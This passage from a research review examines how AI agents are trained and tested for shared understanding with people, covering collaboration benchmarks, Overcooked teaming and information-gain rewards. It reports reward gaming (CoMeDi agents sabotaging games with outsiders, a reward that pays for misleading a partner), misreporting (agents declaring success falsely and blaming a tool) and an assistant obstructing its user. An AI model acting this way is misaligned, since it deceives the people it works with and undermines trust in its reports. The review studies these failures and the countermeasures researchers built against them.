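The students had a fair idea of how much they understood. Their ratings of their own understanding explained about a third of the variation in their comprehension scores, and their ratings of how easily they could extend the code explained about a fifth of the variation in how accurately they extended it. Self-reports are therefore useful for checking a group's understanding, though they are a poor guide to any one person's.

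Agent users reported weaker understanding but still preferred the agent. Chatbot users also preferred the agent for new tasks, rating their preference for it at 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot. One student asked, "What's the point of learning all this" if the AI could build it. Training an agent on such preferences would reward speed and ease more than understanding.

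People can also prefer one partner over another when the team scores are similar. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu and colleagues (2021) had people play the card game with two agents without telling them which was which. One, SmartBot, follows rules that programmers wrote. The other learned to play through reinforcement learning with other-play, a method meant to keep agents from relying on arbitrary conventions. The difference in team scores was not statistically significant, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They rated it higher on nearly all the subjective measures, which covered teamwork, trust and how well they could interpret the agent's play.

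Those ratings reveal a problem that the score would not have shown, since people may stop using a partner they find baffling. But they do not show that people understood SmartBot better. To test that, a researcher would have to ask players what each agent's hints meant or what it would do next.

User satisfaction ratings can mislead in either direction. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 web browser tasks, such as ordering food or comparing products. A language model simulated users with 44 different personas. Each simulated user put the task in their own words, answered the agent's questions and rated the result from 1 to 5. Average task completion was 0.689 with the original instructions and 0.441 with the users' versions.

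An agent can meet every requirement on the checker's list and still miss something the user cared about. Among the 646 runs in which the agent fully completed a persona's task, 62.7 per cent received the top rating and 25.9 per cent received 3 or less, compared with 84.1 and 9.5 per cent for tasks completed from the original instructions.

The researchers also asked users whether the task was done, first when the agent reported back and again after showing them what had changed on the website. This comes closer to measuring understanding than a satisfaction rating does. Of 800 failed tasks that required an action, such as sending an email, users at first thought 56 per cent were done, and 27 per cent after seeing the evidence. The fall suggests that many users were initially wrong about the state of the work.

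Some of these users were right, however, because the checker was measuring a goal they no longer had. In one task, a simulated older user who was hiring a freelancer wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer, so the checker marked the task as failed, but the user gave it 5 out of 5. Across the benchmark, stops that users had asked for accounted for 11.2 per cent of the cases in which a persona's version of a task scored below the original.

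Li and colleagues traced where the other losses arose by recording whether the user mentioned each requirement, whether the agent acted on it and whether the result met it. In 59.9 per cent of the lower-scoring cases, the agent acted on what the user had raised and still got something wrong. In 17.1 per cent, the agent missed only requirements that the user had never mentioned. These labels help separate missing information from poor execution, but an agent that acts on a requirement and fails may have misunderstood it or just clicked the wrong button.

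All the satisfaction figures come from simulated users. Li and colleagues cite a comparison in which 451 people replaced the simulated users on another benchmark. The simulated users were more verbose and polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. Real users who leave more unsaid may be harder for an agent to understand.

### Scoring collaboration separately from completion

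A researcher can also judge how an agent behaves towards its partner. *REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that operate a computer through typed commands. It tested 11 models on 101 tasks, each in two versions. In one version, the agent received all the instructions at the start and worked alone. In the other, a simulated user revealed them gradually, changed some requirements, and created six situations that called for good collaboration. For example, the user might ask the agent to bundle files, some of them sensitive, to see whether it noticed the risk. A program checked the finished work, and a language model judged the collaboration against a checklist.

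In one set of runs covering all 11 models, the average success rate was 47.4 per cent without a user and 46.8 per cent with one. Of the successful runs with a user, 91.0 per cent failed at least one applicable collaboration check.

That figure depends heavily on the number of chances to fail. If an agent handled each of six situations correctly 67 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then in 91 per cent of runs it would fail at least one of them (1 − 0.67⁶ ≈ 0.91). Some checks also measure safe handling of files and passwords rather than shared understanding. The result shows that success on the task is weak evidence that the whole collaboration went well, but it does not mean that 91 per cent of users misunderstood something.

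Results for particular situations are more informative. The agents followed successive changes in requirements 98.8 per cent of the time, but kept to earlier constraints only 54.4 per cent of the time and handled conflicting instructions correctly only 29.3 per cent. An agent that responds well to the latest message may therefore have lost track of the goal the user built up over several messages.

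An agent can sound as if it shares an understanding when it does not. When agents failed to keep to an earlier constraint, the finished work contradicted the constraint in 91.3 per cent of cases. Among such cases where Liu and colleagues also checked what the agent said, 53.3 per cent passed every communication check. Researchers therefore have to look at what an agent does as well as ask whether it has understood.

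Two models can have nearly equal task scores but differ greatly in how well they collaborate. With the same supporting software, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 50.0 and 49.5 per cent of the tasks with a user, but their overall collaboration scores were 43.4 and 17.1 out of 100. That score counts a type of situation as passed only if the model handles it correctly at least 75 per cent of the time, so a 74 per cent success rate earns no credit. Any composite, including the alignment score that researchers use for the training method BiCA, can hide which part of understanding is weak, so reports should include the separate results too.

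The benchmark also doesn't measure the person's understanding. It checks whether an agent makes its plans and progress visible, but a script can't determine whether a reader would have understood them.

Researchers can read the whole conversation between two agents and look for errors. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) had pairs of copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, solve four kinds of puzzle in which the partners had different information or tools. In one puzzle, one agent saw a map and the other had to move across it. The pairs solved 60.5 per cent of 400 puzzles. Hernandez and Wilson then used the same model to list errors in the transcripts, and sorted the 1,621 errors into six groups by similarity.

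Verification failures made up 34.7 per cent. In these, agents did not check their progress, declared success too early or lost track of the task's shared state. Grounding failures, in which vague or repetitive messages left partners without a common reference, made up another 17.4 per cent. In one puzzle, a checking tool reported one remaining difference between two grids, but both agents declared that the grids matched and blamed the tool.

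A count of misunderstandings needs to record whether the partners repaired them, because some errors can be more common in successful conversations. Verification failures appeared in 89.3 per cent of successful conversations and only 70.3 per cent of unsuccessful ones. Hernandez and Wilson suggest that successful pairs may have engaged more actively, which would give them more opportunities to make errors and recover. Once they accounted for the other kinds of error, verification failures were associated with worse outcomes. Grounding failures were more common in unsuccessful conversations even before this adjustment, at 62.7 against 42.1 per cent.

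When the researchers added instructions based on all six categories to the agents' prompts, the success rate rose to 70.5 per cent (p = 0.019). The instructions ranged from giving clearer descriptions to not repeating failed answers, so the gain can't be credited to better grounding alone.

### A minimum set of measurements

To judge an added term, a researcher needs to compare three agents: the one that existed before training, one trained further on task reward alone, and one trained further with the added term. The last two should start from the same point and get the same amount of training. Otherwise, an improvement that comes from extra practice could look like an effect of the term. For each agent, the researcher should record at least the following:

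1. The task score with the training partner, with separately trained agents and with people who are new to the agent.
2. Both partners' answers, at two or three points during the task, about the goal, the state of the work, the next step and who will take it. The researcher should compare the answers with the facts and with each other, and check the agent's answers against what it then does.
3. The person's answers afterwards, without the work in view, about what its main parts are for and what would happen if one of them changed.
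4. The person's success on a follow-up job without the agent, along with the quality of the work at the start of that job.
5. The person's own ratings of their understanding and of the agent, and whether they think the task is done, before and after they see the evidence.

Each agent should be tested with a new group of people, because anyone who has already done the task will understand it better the second time. Asking questions during the task may make people pay closer attention, so some participants should be questioned only at the end. If training rewarded correct answers to particular questions, the test must use different ones.

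The groups also need to be large enough to detect the effect. A common rule of thumb for comparing two averages is that each group needs about 16/d² people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size d. An effect of 0.8 requires about 25 people per group, and Balepur and colleagues had 27. If an added term closed only half of a gap that size, the effect would be 0.4, and the researcher would need about 100 people for each agent.

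## Changing the training partner, the time horizon or the agent's knowledge of the goal

Researchers can sometimes narrow a gap in understanding without changing the reward. If misunderstandings lower the agent's score during training, it has an incentive to clear them up, and the designer does not have to measure understanding or decide how much to reward it. In Overcooked, agents made more use of the onions people offered them in the kitchen where neither cook could make soup alone, which hints at this effect.

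In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities, including language and social intelligence, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In their example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would earn more if it could tell from a conversation that a mess was coming, or persuade young children to make less of one, so nobody would need to reward language or social skill separately. Their main precedent is the board game Go, where researchers first worked on openings, tactics and endgames with a separate objective for each. The program AlphaZero learned from a single reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and became good at all three.

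The success of self-play in Go gives only limited support for using it to train collaborators. When one player's gain is the other's loss, an optimal strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, so an agent can safely learn it by playing itself. Cooperative games have no such guarantee, as the example of the two codes for long and short screws showed.

The hypothesis also assumes that the agent is good at maximising reward and that the environment is complex enough to require a given ability. A robot that cleans a kitchen alone, for example, has no use for language. The hypothesis concerns the agent's abilities, so even if it is true, the robot's partner may learn nothing. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) disputes the broader claim that a single number can suffice as a reward. That dispute does not settle whether the task reward J is enough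 without the added term U, because J + λU is also a single number.

### When a question pays for itself

Suppose the robot is about to put up a shelf that Ana wants either high or low. It gets a reward of 10 for the right height and 0 for the wrong one. It can ask Ana first to learn which height she wants, but asking lowers the reward by 1.

| Robot's odds on Ana's choice | Act at once | Ask first |
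|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 5 | 9 |
| 95/5 | 9.5 | 9 |

If the robot's best guess is right with probability p, acting at once earns 10p on average. Asking always earns 9, so asking is better whenever p is below 0.9. An agent that maximises task reward will therefore learn to ask when it is unsure and act when it is nearly certain, even without a separate reward for asking.

Whether the robot learns to ask depends on the training setup. If the designer tells the robot Ana's choice during training, or if every training partner wants the shelf high, asking loses 1 point and gains nothing. If training scores only the robot's next move, a question earns −1, while a guess at even odds earns 5 on average. Heavy discounting also favors guessing. If a reward one step later counts for only half as much, asking earns 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4, which is still less than 5. Asking is also useless if the training partner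 can't answer as a person would. The designer can change all of these conditions without changing the reward for a correctly placed shelf.

### Partners who differ from one another

A listener trained with one speaker needs to learn only one code for the screws. Suppose instead that it meets a new speaker in each ten-round episode, and that half of the speakers use each code. After each round, the listener sees whether it fetched the right screws. A listener that always assumes code A earns 100 with half of the speakers and 0 with the others, for an average of 50. A listener that guesses in the first round and then works out the code from the result averages 5 in that round and earns 90 over the other nine, for an average of 95. Task reward now favours learning about the partner, as long as the listener can remember earlier rounds.

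Researchers usually build such a population in two stages. In a method called fictitious co-play, they first train many pairs of agents through self-play, each from a different random seed. They keep the finished agents and some earlier, less skilled versions of each. They then freeze this pool and train a new agent with partners drawn from it. The seeds are meant to supply different conventions and the earlier versions different levels of skill. The new agent maximises its average task return over the pool:

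J(π) = E[ S(π, π_partner) ]

S is the return that the two policies earn together, and E averages over the partners.

Training partners from different random seeds does not guarantee that they will collaborate differently. Two Overcooked agents may walk different routes to the same pot and still work together well. Methods that reward agents for choosing different actions can fill a pool with such trivial variations. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) uses the task score to identify meaningful differences. If two agents score well together, their conventions are compatible and the pool needs only one of them. The paper's algorithm, CoMeDi, therefore trains each new partner to score well with a copy of itself and badly with the most compatible agent already in the pool.

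This creates an incentive to cheat. An agent can put a plate in a strange place at the start of the game and watch whether its partner picks it up. A copy of itself will do so. If the partner does not, the agent knows it is playing with an outsider and sabotages the game. The pair's low score then makes two similar strategies look incompatible. CoMeDi discourages this with a third element, mixed-play. An episode begins with a random mixture of moves from both kinds of pairing and switches without warning to self-play, and only the self-play part counts. An agent that has given up on its partner loses points after the switch. The whole objective for a new partner πₙ is:

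maximise J(πₙ, πₙ) − αJ(πₙ, π*) + βJ_M(πₙ, π*)

Here π* is the most compatible existing agent, J_M is the mixed-play return, and α and β are weights. In a small game where two players move along a beam, agents trained with β = 0 stepped off the beam in 16 per cent of games with an outsider. At β = 0.5 they never stepped off, and they earned the full score when paired with themselves. At β = 1 they copied the first convention exactly in 24 per cent of games, so the penalty for sabotage had begun to reduce diversity.

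These terms shape the training partners. Sarkar and colleagues trained the agent that would play with people on its self-play return plus a term for imitating the partners in the pool, with no measure of what a person understands. They then tested four agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring, a kitchen where cooks easily block each other. The CoMeDi agent averaged 3.68. The version without mixed-play averaged 2.48, an agent trained on a pool with varied actions averaged 2.24, and a self-play agent averaged 2.08. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, so the CoMeDi agent did slightly better than the expert (p = 0.045).

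Sarkar and colleagues checked which of the pool's eight conventions people's games resembled. Twenty of the 25 players mostly followed the first, which was the self-play agent's own convention, yet that agent scored worst. Covering a wider range of conventions can therefore explain only part of the gain. No player followed one convention throughout, and the CoMeDi agent was probably better at recovering when people departed from the expected pattern.

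### Partners who want something else

All the partners in such a pool still try to score as many points as possible, but a person may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows the problem in a kitchen that serves onion soup and tomato soup. The tomatoes are far away, so every partner in an ordinary pool learned to cook only onions. An agent trained with them kept adding onions to its partner's tomato soup, which made the soup worthless.

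Yu and colleagues gave some of the training partners hidden rewards of their own. They listed events such as picking up an ingredient or delivering a soup, and drew a random weight for each:

R_hidden = w₁ × event₁ + w₂ × event₂ + …

One partner might gain points for handling tomatoes and lose them for handling onions. The researchers removed partners that behaved too much alike and filled half of the pool with ordinary agents. The agent in training still earned only the game's points, but when its partner always chose tomatoes, it had to adapt to that preference to earn them.

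With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the new agent scored 277.9, compared with 15.6 to 23.3 for agents trained on three ordinary pools. The gap was much smaller when the script also delivered soup: the new agent scored 234.6 and the others 165 to 180. Sixty volunteers then played with the agents, 12 in each of five kitchens. When the volunteers tried to score as high as possible, all the agents did about equally well in two simple kitchens. The new agent did better in the more complicated Counter Circuit, and in a kitchen with many kinds of order it scored 383, compared with 317 to 324 for the others. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, it was the only agent that ever correctly added a tomato to a partly filled pot.

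So the agent can learn to act on a preference that its own reward omits. But the designer has to think of the relevant events in advance. An agent trained with a pool of partners whose hidden rewards concern only ingredients and soups gets little practice with someone who wants the counters kept clear.

### New partners in new kitchens

A household robot will have to work with people and in rooms it has not encountered before. Earlier research found that training a self-play agent in many generated kitchens helped it work with people, even though it had trained only with itself. A plausible reason is that habits tied to a particular counter are of little use when the layout keeps changing.

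Some conventions remain even when agents train in varied environments. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a simple game in which two agents earn a reward only if they go to the same one of two places. Agents trained through self-play with many locations did well in new locations, but their scores fell when they were paired with a new partner. In new locations with new partners, they earned about half as much as agents trained with both varied locations and varied partners.

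For Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues trained a set of partners across generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late versions of each. They then trained the final agent with six of these partners and their earlier versions, also across generated kitchens, and tested it in two of the original kitchens, which it had not seen in training. Seventy-three people each played one of these two kitchens with six types of agent in random order. The final agent earned the highest average return, ahead of the CoMeDi agent and others that had trained in the test kitchens. People also rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating.

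The agent adjusted to its partner's skill. In one position, the nearer pot held one onion and the farther pot held two, and each needed three. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually put its onion in the nearer pot, where the partner would probably add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to walk to the farther pot and finish that soup itself. Zhang and colleagues could also estimate the partner's skill from the agent's internal state. When they applied the same method to games with people, the estimates loosely matched how experienced the players said they were. They note that the agent had picked up on its partners' general skill rather than the intentions of a particular partner.

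Task reward alone does not account for the result, because Zhang and colleagues also trained the agent to predict the next state of the game, which partly depends on the partner's next action. When they removed this term, scores between separately trained agents clearly fell. The amount of diversity in the pool does not explain the result either. CoMeDi's pool was the most varied by a measure that compares the partners' choices of action, at 0.429 compared with 0.299 for the new method. That measure also counts trivial differences in route, so it may be a poor guide to how many useful conventions a pool contains.

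### Counting what happens after the next reply

Developers often train language models by rating one reply at a time. A complete-looking answer then tends to score better than a question, even when the answer rests on a wrong guess. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, instead scored each reply by the conversation it was likely to lead to. Their "multiturn-aware reward" for a reply m is:

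MR(m | h, g) = E[ R*(h + m + f | g) ]

Here h is the conversation so far, g is the user's goal, and f is a possible continuation. R* scores the whole conversation, and E averages over continuations.

To estimate this, Wu and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, play the user. It was given the goal and imitated the style of the user's earlier messages. For each candidate reply, they simulated several continuations and averaged the scores. Simulating every conversation to the end would have taken a lot of computation, so they looked ahead by at most one, two or three turns. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to favour the replies with higher scores.

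In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplies code that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. Another asks which options the user wants. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. An immediate test of task success gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When task success was measured two or three turns ahead, the question scored far higher, because the user's answers led to a program that passed every test.

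The reward in this method includes more than task success:

R* = task success − length penalty + engagement score

The penalty discourages long conversations, and a language model awards the engagement score. Any difference in results between this method and ordinary training could therefore come from these additions rather than the longer horizon. Wu and colleagues checked this on document editing by using the same penalty and score to judge only the immediate reply. That version did worse than the versions that accounted for later turns, which is good evidence that the horizon matters.

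With simulated users, the share of coding tests passed rose from 9.3 per cent for the original model to 11.0 per cent when a prompt told it to ask questions, and to as much as 14.0 per cent after training. On a new task, the trained model asked for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent, but also on about 28 per cent of questions that were already clear, up from 10 per cent. In the terms of the shelf example, it had learned to ask more often, but not precisely when p is high enough to act.

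Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants: the original model, the prompted version or the trained one. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time spent by 10.4 per cent relative to the original. People also worked 15.6 per cent faster with it than with the prompted version, which they found repetitive. One participant praised the trained model for "making you think of things you never thought of", while another complained that it asked for information they had already given. These ratings and times suggest better collaboration, but the study did not test whether the assistant had understood what people wanted, or what people had learned about their own document.

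The simulated user limits what the agent can learn. If the simulated user answers every question patiently and completely, the agent will learn to ask questions that a real person might skip. A short time horizon also leaves out misunderstandings that surface later. For example, an agent trained to look only two turns ahead isn't rewarded for preventing a misunderstanding that surfaces in the tenth turn.

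### A goal that only the person knows

In an assistance game, the person and the agent receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Researchers also call this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The objective looks like the ordinary one for a team, with an extra quantity θ that stands for the person's goal:

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

H is the person and R is the robot. The person's policy can depend on θ, while the robot's can depend only on what it has seen, so the robot has to infer the goal from the person's behaviour.

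*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking task in which a person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup and cannot tell the robot which. The sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread. The soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. At each turn, the person and the robot can each prepare one portion or wait.

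Suppose the person ignores the robot's uncertainty and starts with a random ingredient from her recipe. She picks bread half of the time if she wants a sandwich and a third of the time if she wants soup. If the robot initially considers both meals equally likely, seeing her pick bread should raise its probability for the sandwich to only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33) = 0.6. In the best joint solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn if she were alone, but here it lets the robot rule out soup. The sandwich needs only three portions, so the pair can still finish it in two turns.

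She teaches the robot because this raises their shared reward. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, make the point explicitly: in their model, the person has no separate wish to improve the robot's understanding, and teaches only to the extent that a better-informed robot is a better helper. They simulated people who choose an action a with a probability that grows with its value Q:

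P(a) ∝ exp(βQ)

A higher β means fewer mistakes. The table shows how often the pair cooked the right one of four recipes.

| Simulated person | No teaching, literal robot | Teaching, robot that expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Many mistakes (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Some mistakes (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Few mistakes (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| No mistakes | 71% | 100% |

A shared reward produced a good deal of understanding when the person's choices were reliable and very little when they were close to random. It also did not remove arbitrary conventions. Fisac and colleagues point out that a person could press a blue button to ask for a blue object or a red one, and either code works if the robot interprets it the same way. Hiding the goal gives both sides a reason to communicate, but they may still choose a code that a newcomer would not guess.

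Malik and colleagues ran a preliminary study of whether real people teach in this way. Twelve people worked with two virtual robots, one that expected to be taught and one that assumed the person was simply cooking. The first robot was only marginally more successful overall (p = 0.08). It did clearly better with five possible recipes but no better with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. But the researchers had told participants which robot expected teaching, and ten participants had a technical background. Many said they behaved much the same way with both robots, which suggests people may teach without being told to, at least in a task that lasts two turns.

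### Assistance games with many possible goals

For years, these games were too hard to solve at a useful size. The standard method plans a human response for every possible goal at once. With five recipes and four moves for each cook, it must consider 4⁵ × 4 = 4,096 combinations at each step. Malik and colleagues reduced this to the robot's four moves by working out the person's best response to each plan separately. Even so, early studies used about ten possible goals or fewer.

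*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant does not. Both gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each wrong change.

The assistant had an incentive to learn the goal from the start, but when trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, it built essentially none of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy for an agent that had to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. They tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped a little, but they warn that this could be dangerous because an assistant might then gain by keeping the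 person from building.

Their own algorithm separates the two problems. One part of a neural network predicts which block belongs in each place, and another predicts what the person will do next. A search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible moves. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 27 per cent of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158. As in the work by Zhang and colleagues, the reward measured only the task, but the training loss also penalised poor predictions.

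The choice of simulated person also affected how good the assistant was. Simulated people trained purely for reward built much faster than real people and predicted real people's actions badly. Those that only imitated recordings were too slow. The best assistants were trained with simulated people that combined imitation and planning, based on 18 recorded sessions with five people.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with new participants, who built the same house alone and with three assistants. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert. With its help, they needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. After a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant could learn from the correction and remove others like them. These results are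 evidence that an agent can come to understand a complicated goal through task reward and prediction. However, the participants already knew the goal, so the study did not test whether an assistant would teach it to someone who did not.

### Where task reward stops being enough

Changing the setting is enough, without an added reward for shared understanding, when a misunderstanding lowers the score before the episode ends, the agent can do something about it, and the training partners react much as people would. The learning algorithm also has to find the better policy, which PPO failed to do in Minecraft. When these conditions hold, a badly chosen added reward could make the agent explain or ask more than the work requires.

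Ana's bracket fails the first condition. Suppose that explaining it lowers the reward by 1 point, and that 30 per cent of owners who get no explanation later have an accident that the designer values at −10. If the episode ends when the bookcase stands, the agent earns more by not explaining. If the episode includes moving house, explaining also prevents an average loss of 3 points, so the agent earns more by explaining, even with task reward alone. A designer can therefore sometimes include later consequences in the task by extending the episode.

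The usual discount could still make later losses negligible. At γ = 0.99, a loss of 3 points that comes 1,000 steps later counts for about 0.0001. The designer would also need a simulated Ana who forgets some explanations, misreads others and, a year later, acts on what she then believes. Building this simulation would require much of the knowledge about human understanding that using task reward alone was supposed to make unnecessary.

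An average score can also hide the needs of particular people. At odds of 95/5, the robot scores highest by fixing the shelf high without asking. If the 5 per cent who need a low shelf are mainly people who use wheelchairs, they get the wrong shelf every time, and training with a representative sample of partners will not change that. The designer can correct this by changing the task score. If a shelf that its owner cannot reach scores −20 instead of 0, acting without asking scores an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, which is less than the robot scores by asking.

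That correction works only for needs the designer can identify and express as a task outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training a coding assistant in an assistance game whose goal is a set of tests, some hidden from the user. The assistant would have a reason to look for bugs the user had missed. But it would earn the same reward whether it explained a bug or fixed it without explanation, even if the user was a student who wanted to learn to find bugs.

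## Rewarding useful information and good questions

To reward the robot for telling Ana about the bracket, a designer needs to measure how much the explanation helped. Several methods from 2026 estimate the probability the partner should assign to the truth before and after a message, and reward the agent for the increase.

The usual measure is surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that someone gives to the truth. If Ana gives the bracket's real purpose a probability of 1/4, her surprisal is 2 bits. At 1/2 it is 1 bit, and at certainty it is 0. An explanation that takes her from 1/4 to 1/2 has an information gain of 1 bit. If she was already certain of the purpose, the same explanation has an information gain of 0.

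Some researchers define information gain as a fall in uncertainty, whichever answer the person ends up believing. Suppose the bracket is a safety part, but Ana thinks it is equally likely to be a spare, and the robot persuades her that it is 90 per cent likely to be a spare. Her uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so this measure would reward the robot for misleading her. Her surprisal at the truth rises from 1 bit to 3.32, so a measure tied to the truth would penalise the robot. But the training program can use this safer measure only if it has the correct answer.

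### A table that no agent sees whole

Chen and colleagues' method, CoSIR (October 2026), trains language models on the divided table of ratings described earlier. The table rates four options on five attributes as poor (−1), average (0) or good (+1). The correct answer is easy to compute because the best option is the one with the highest total. Teams of two to four agents talk for several rounds before they choose. In 45 per cent of the tasks, the ratings that everyone can see favour a wrong option, and the right one scores highest only when the agents pool what each of them alone knows.

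The training program records which ratings each agent has seen or heard. A Bayesian evaluator then considers every complete table that fits this record and has a single winner. It treats these tables as equally likely and calculates how often each option wins.

In a small version with two options, X and Y, and one rating each, there are nine possible tables. Excluding the three ties, X wins three of the remaining six, so its probability of winning is 1/2. If an agent learns that X's rating is +1, only two tables without a tie remain and X wins both, so the probability rises to 1. If the agent instead learns that X's rating is 0, X wins one of the two remaining tables, so the probability stays at 1/2. When X is the right choice, learning the +1 is therefore worth one bit and learning the 0 is worth nothing, even though both are true and new to the agent.

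Chen and colleagues add up the surprisal of all the agents and call the result team surprisal:

Φ = −Σᵢ log₂ P(best option | what agent i has seen and heard)

A message is worth the amount by which it lowers Φ. Suppose only Agent 1 knows that Option A has a good safety rating. For each of its two teammates, the evaluator assigns the best option a probability of 1/4 before they hear this rating and 1/2 afterwards. This lowers the surprisal by one bit for each teammate, so the message is worth two bits.

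The program bases the reward for a question on what a truthful answer would be worth. If Agent 2 asks for the safety rating before Agent 1 mentions it, the question is also worth two bits. The program multiplies this value by the chance that the agent who holds the rating will get another turn, and gives the reward immediately, whether or not anyone later answers. To encourage answers, the program deducts 0.10 each time an agent takes a turn and ignores a request it could have met.

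Another reward encourages agents to use information. Each agent privately names an option and adds up the ratings it knows. Its reward is the probability that the evaluator gives to that option, plus the share of totals the agent got right. An agent that has heard a false rating can still score well with a wrong choice if the choice follows from its evidence. Unlike a reward for consensus, this one gives agents nothing extra for choosing what the others chose.

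### Why invented and repeated facts do not pay

If the reward depended only on team surprisal, an agent could invent a rating and earn points whenever it happened to favour the right option. CoSIR therefore gives a positive reward only for a statement that is true and that the speaker has a basis for, either in its own part of the table or in something it has heard. Every statement also costs 0.01, to discourage repetition. The values in bits count for 70 per cent, because listeners miss 30 per cent of ordinary messages. These rules give the following rewards:

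| Statement | Reward |
|---|---|
| True rating worth two bits to the listeners | +1.39 |
| True rating that every listener already has | −0.01 |
| True rating that makes the right option look worse for now | −0.01 |
| False rating that the speaker heard and passed on faithfully | −0.01 |
| Invented rating that happens to favour the right option | −0.05 |
| Invented rating that costs the listeners two bits | −1.45 |

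An agent can't increase its reward by making a false statement and then correcting it, because the program scores the correction as if the false statement had never been made. An agent gets no reward for asking again for a rating while the first request is still open, and it loses 0.10 for asking for a rating that is already in its own part of the table.

The method also discourages private codes. A fixed copy of a language model, with a set of rules, checks each message for an option, an attribute and a rating in ordinary words. A signal such as one tap to mean long screws would earn no information reward, even if the listener understood it.

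The evaluator, however, computes what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the messages if it believed every report. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that lowering team surprisal does not necessarily improve the models' choices. Rewards like these may also change which policy is best, which is part of the problem of choosing their weight.

### CoSIR against a reward for the final result

Chen and colleagues trained the same three models in the same environment, using only a reward for the team's final result. They tested all the models on seven other tasks, including choosing an option from scattered facts, counting words across divided lists and solving mathematical problems through conversation. The table shows how much each kind of training raised the sum of the seven scores, each out of 100.

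| Model | Final result only | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +11.12 | +31.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.74 | +24.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +3.06 | +27.92 |

A gain of 31.85 averages about 4.6 points per task. Qwen3-8B improved most on HiddenBench, where agents choose an option using facts that only some of them have. The model scored 64.2 before training, 67.3 after training on the final result alone and 75.0 after CoSIR. Gemma scored slightly higher after training on the final result alone (41.2) than after CoSIR (40.0).

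These results favour detailed feedback, but they do not show how much the communication rewards contributed. CoSIR also rewards private answers and compares 16 possible messages at each turn, while the other method gives one score to a whole discussion. Chen and colleagues did not train a version with only the communication rewards or only the private-answer rewards. Some of the gap may therefore come from practice at adding up evidence, or from crediting individual messages more precisely.

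The models shared more information after CoSIR. On HiddenBench, the share of private facts that agents disclosed rose from 68.5 to 74.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B, from 24.5 to 33.9 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 9.9 to 15.3 per cent for Gemma. In one word-counting task, a trained agent listed its four words along with a wrong count, and a teammate corrected the mistake. The untrained agents had repeated their counts without showing the words, and all four gave the wrong total.

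A language model also looked for failures in conversations from three of the tasks:

| Share of conversations in which agents… | Before | After CoSIR |
|---|---|---|
| ignored a teammate's input | 26.3% | 22.8% |
| went ahead without needed clarification | 36.4% | 32.0% |
| checked their work incompletely or not at all | 51.3% | 45.9% |
| withheld information | 18.5% | 18.7% |
| repeated steps | 85.1% | 85.6% |
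| did not recognise when to stop | 18.5% | 22.4% |

Oddly, agents disclosed more facts but withheld information just as often. The disclosure measure counts particular facts that an agent stated, whereas the withholding measure is a judgement about a whole conversation. The penalty for repeating a rating also did not reduce repeated steps in these new tasks. All the figures on behaviour compare CoSIR with the untrained models, so training on the final result alone might have produced some of the same changes.

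### How to ask and when to ask

CoSIR's agents know that they are missing ratings, but an assistant has a harder job when a person leaves something out without noticing. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give the example of a user who asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. If the assistant asks for "more context", the user just rephrases the question, whereas if it asks which period the user means, the user says 2019 and the assistant can give the right figure.

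Their method, CIGAsk, adds two terms to the score for the final answer. One rewards the agent for how it asks:

gain = log P_ref(y* | conversation with the reply) − log P_ref(y* | same conversation with the reply removed)

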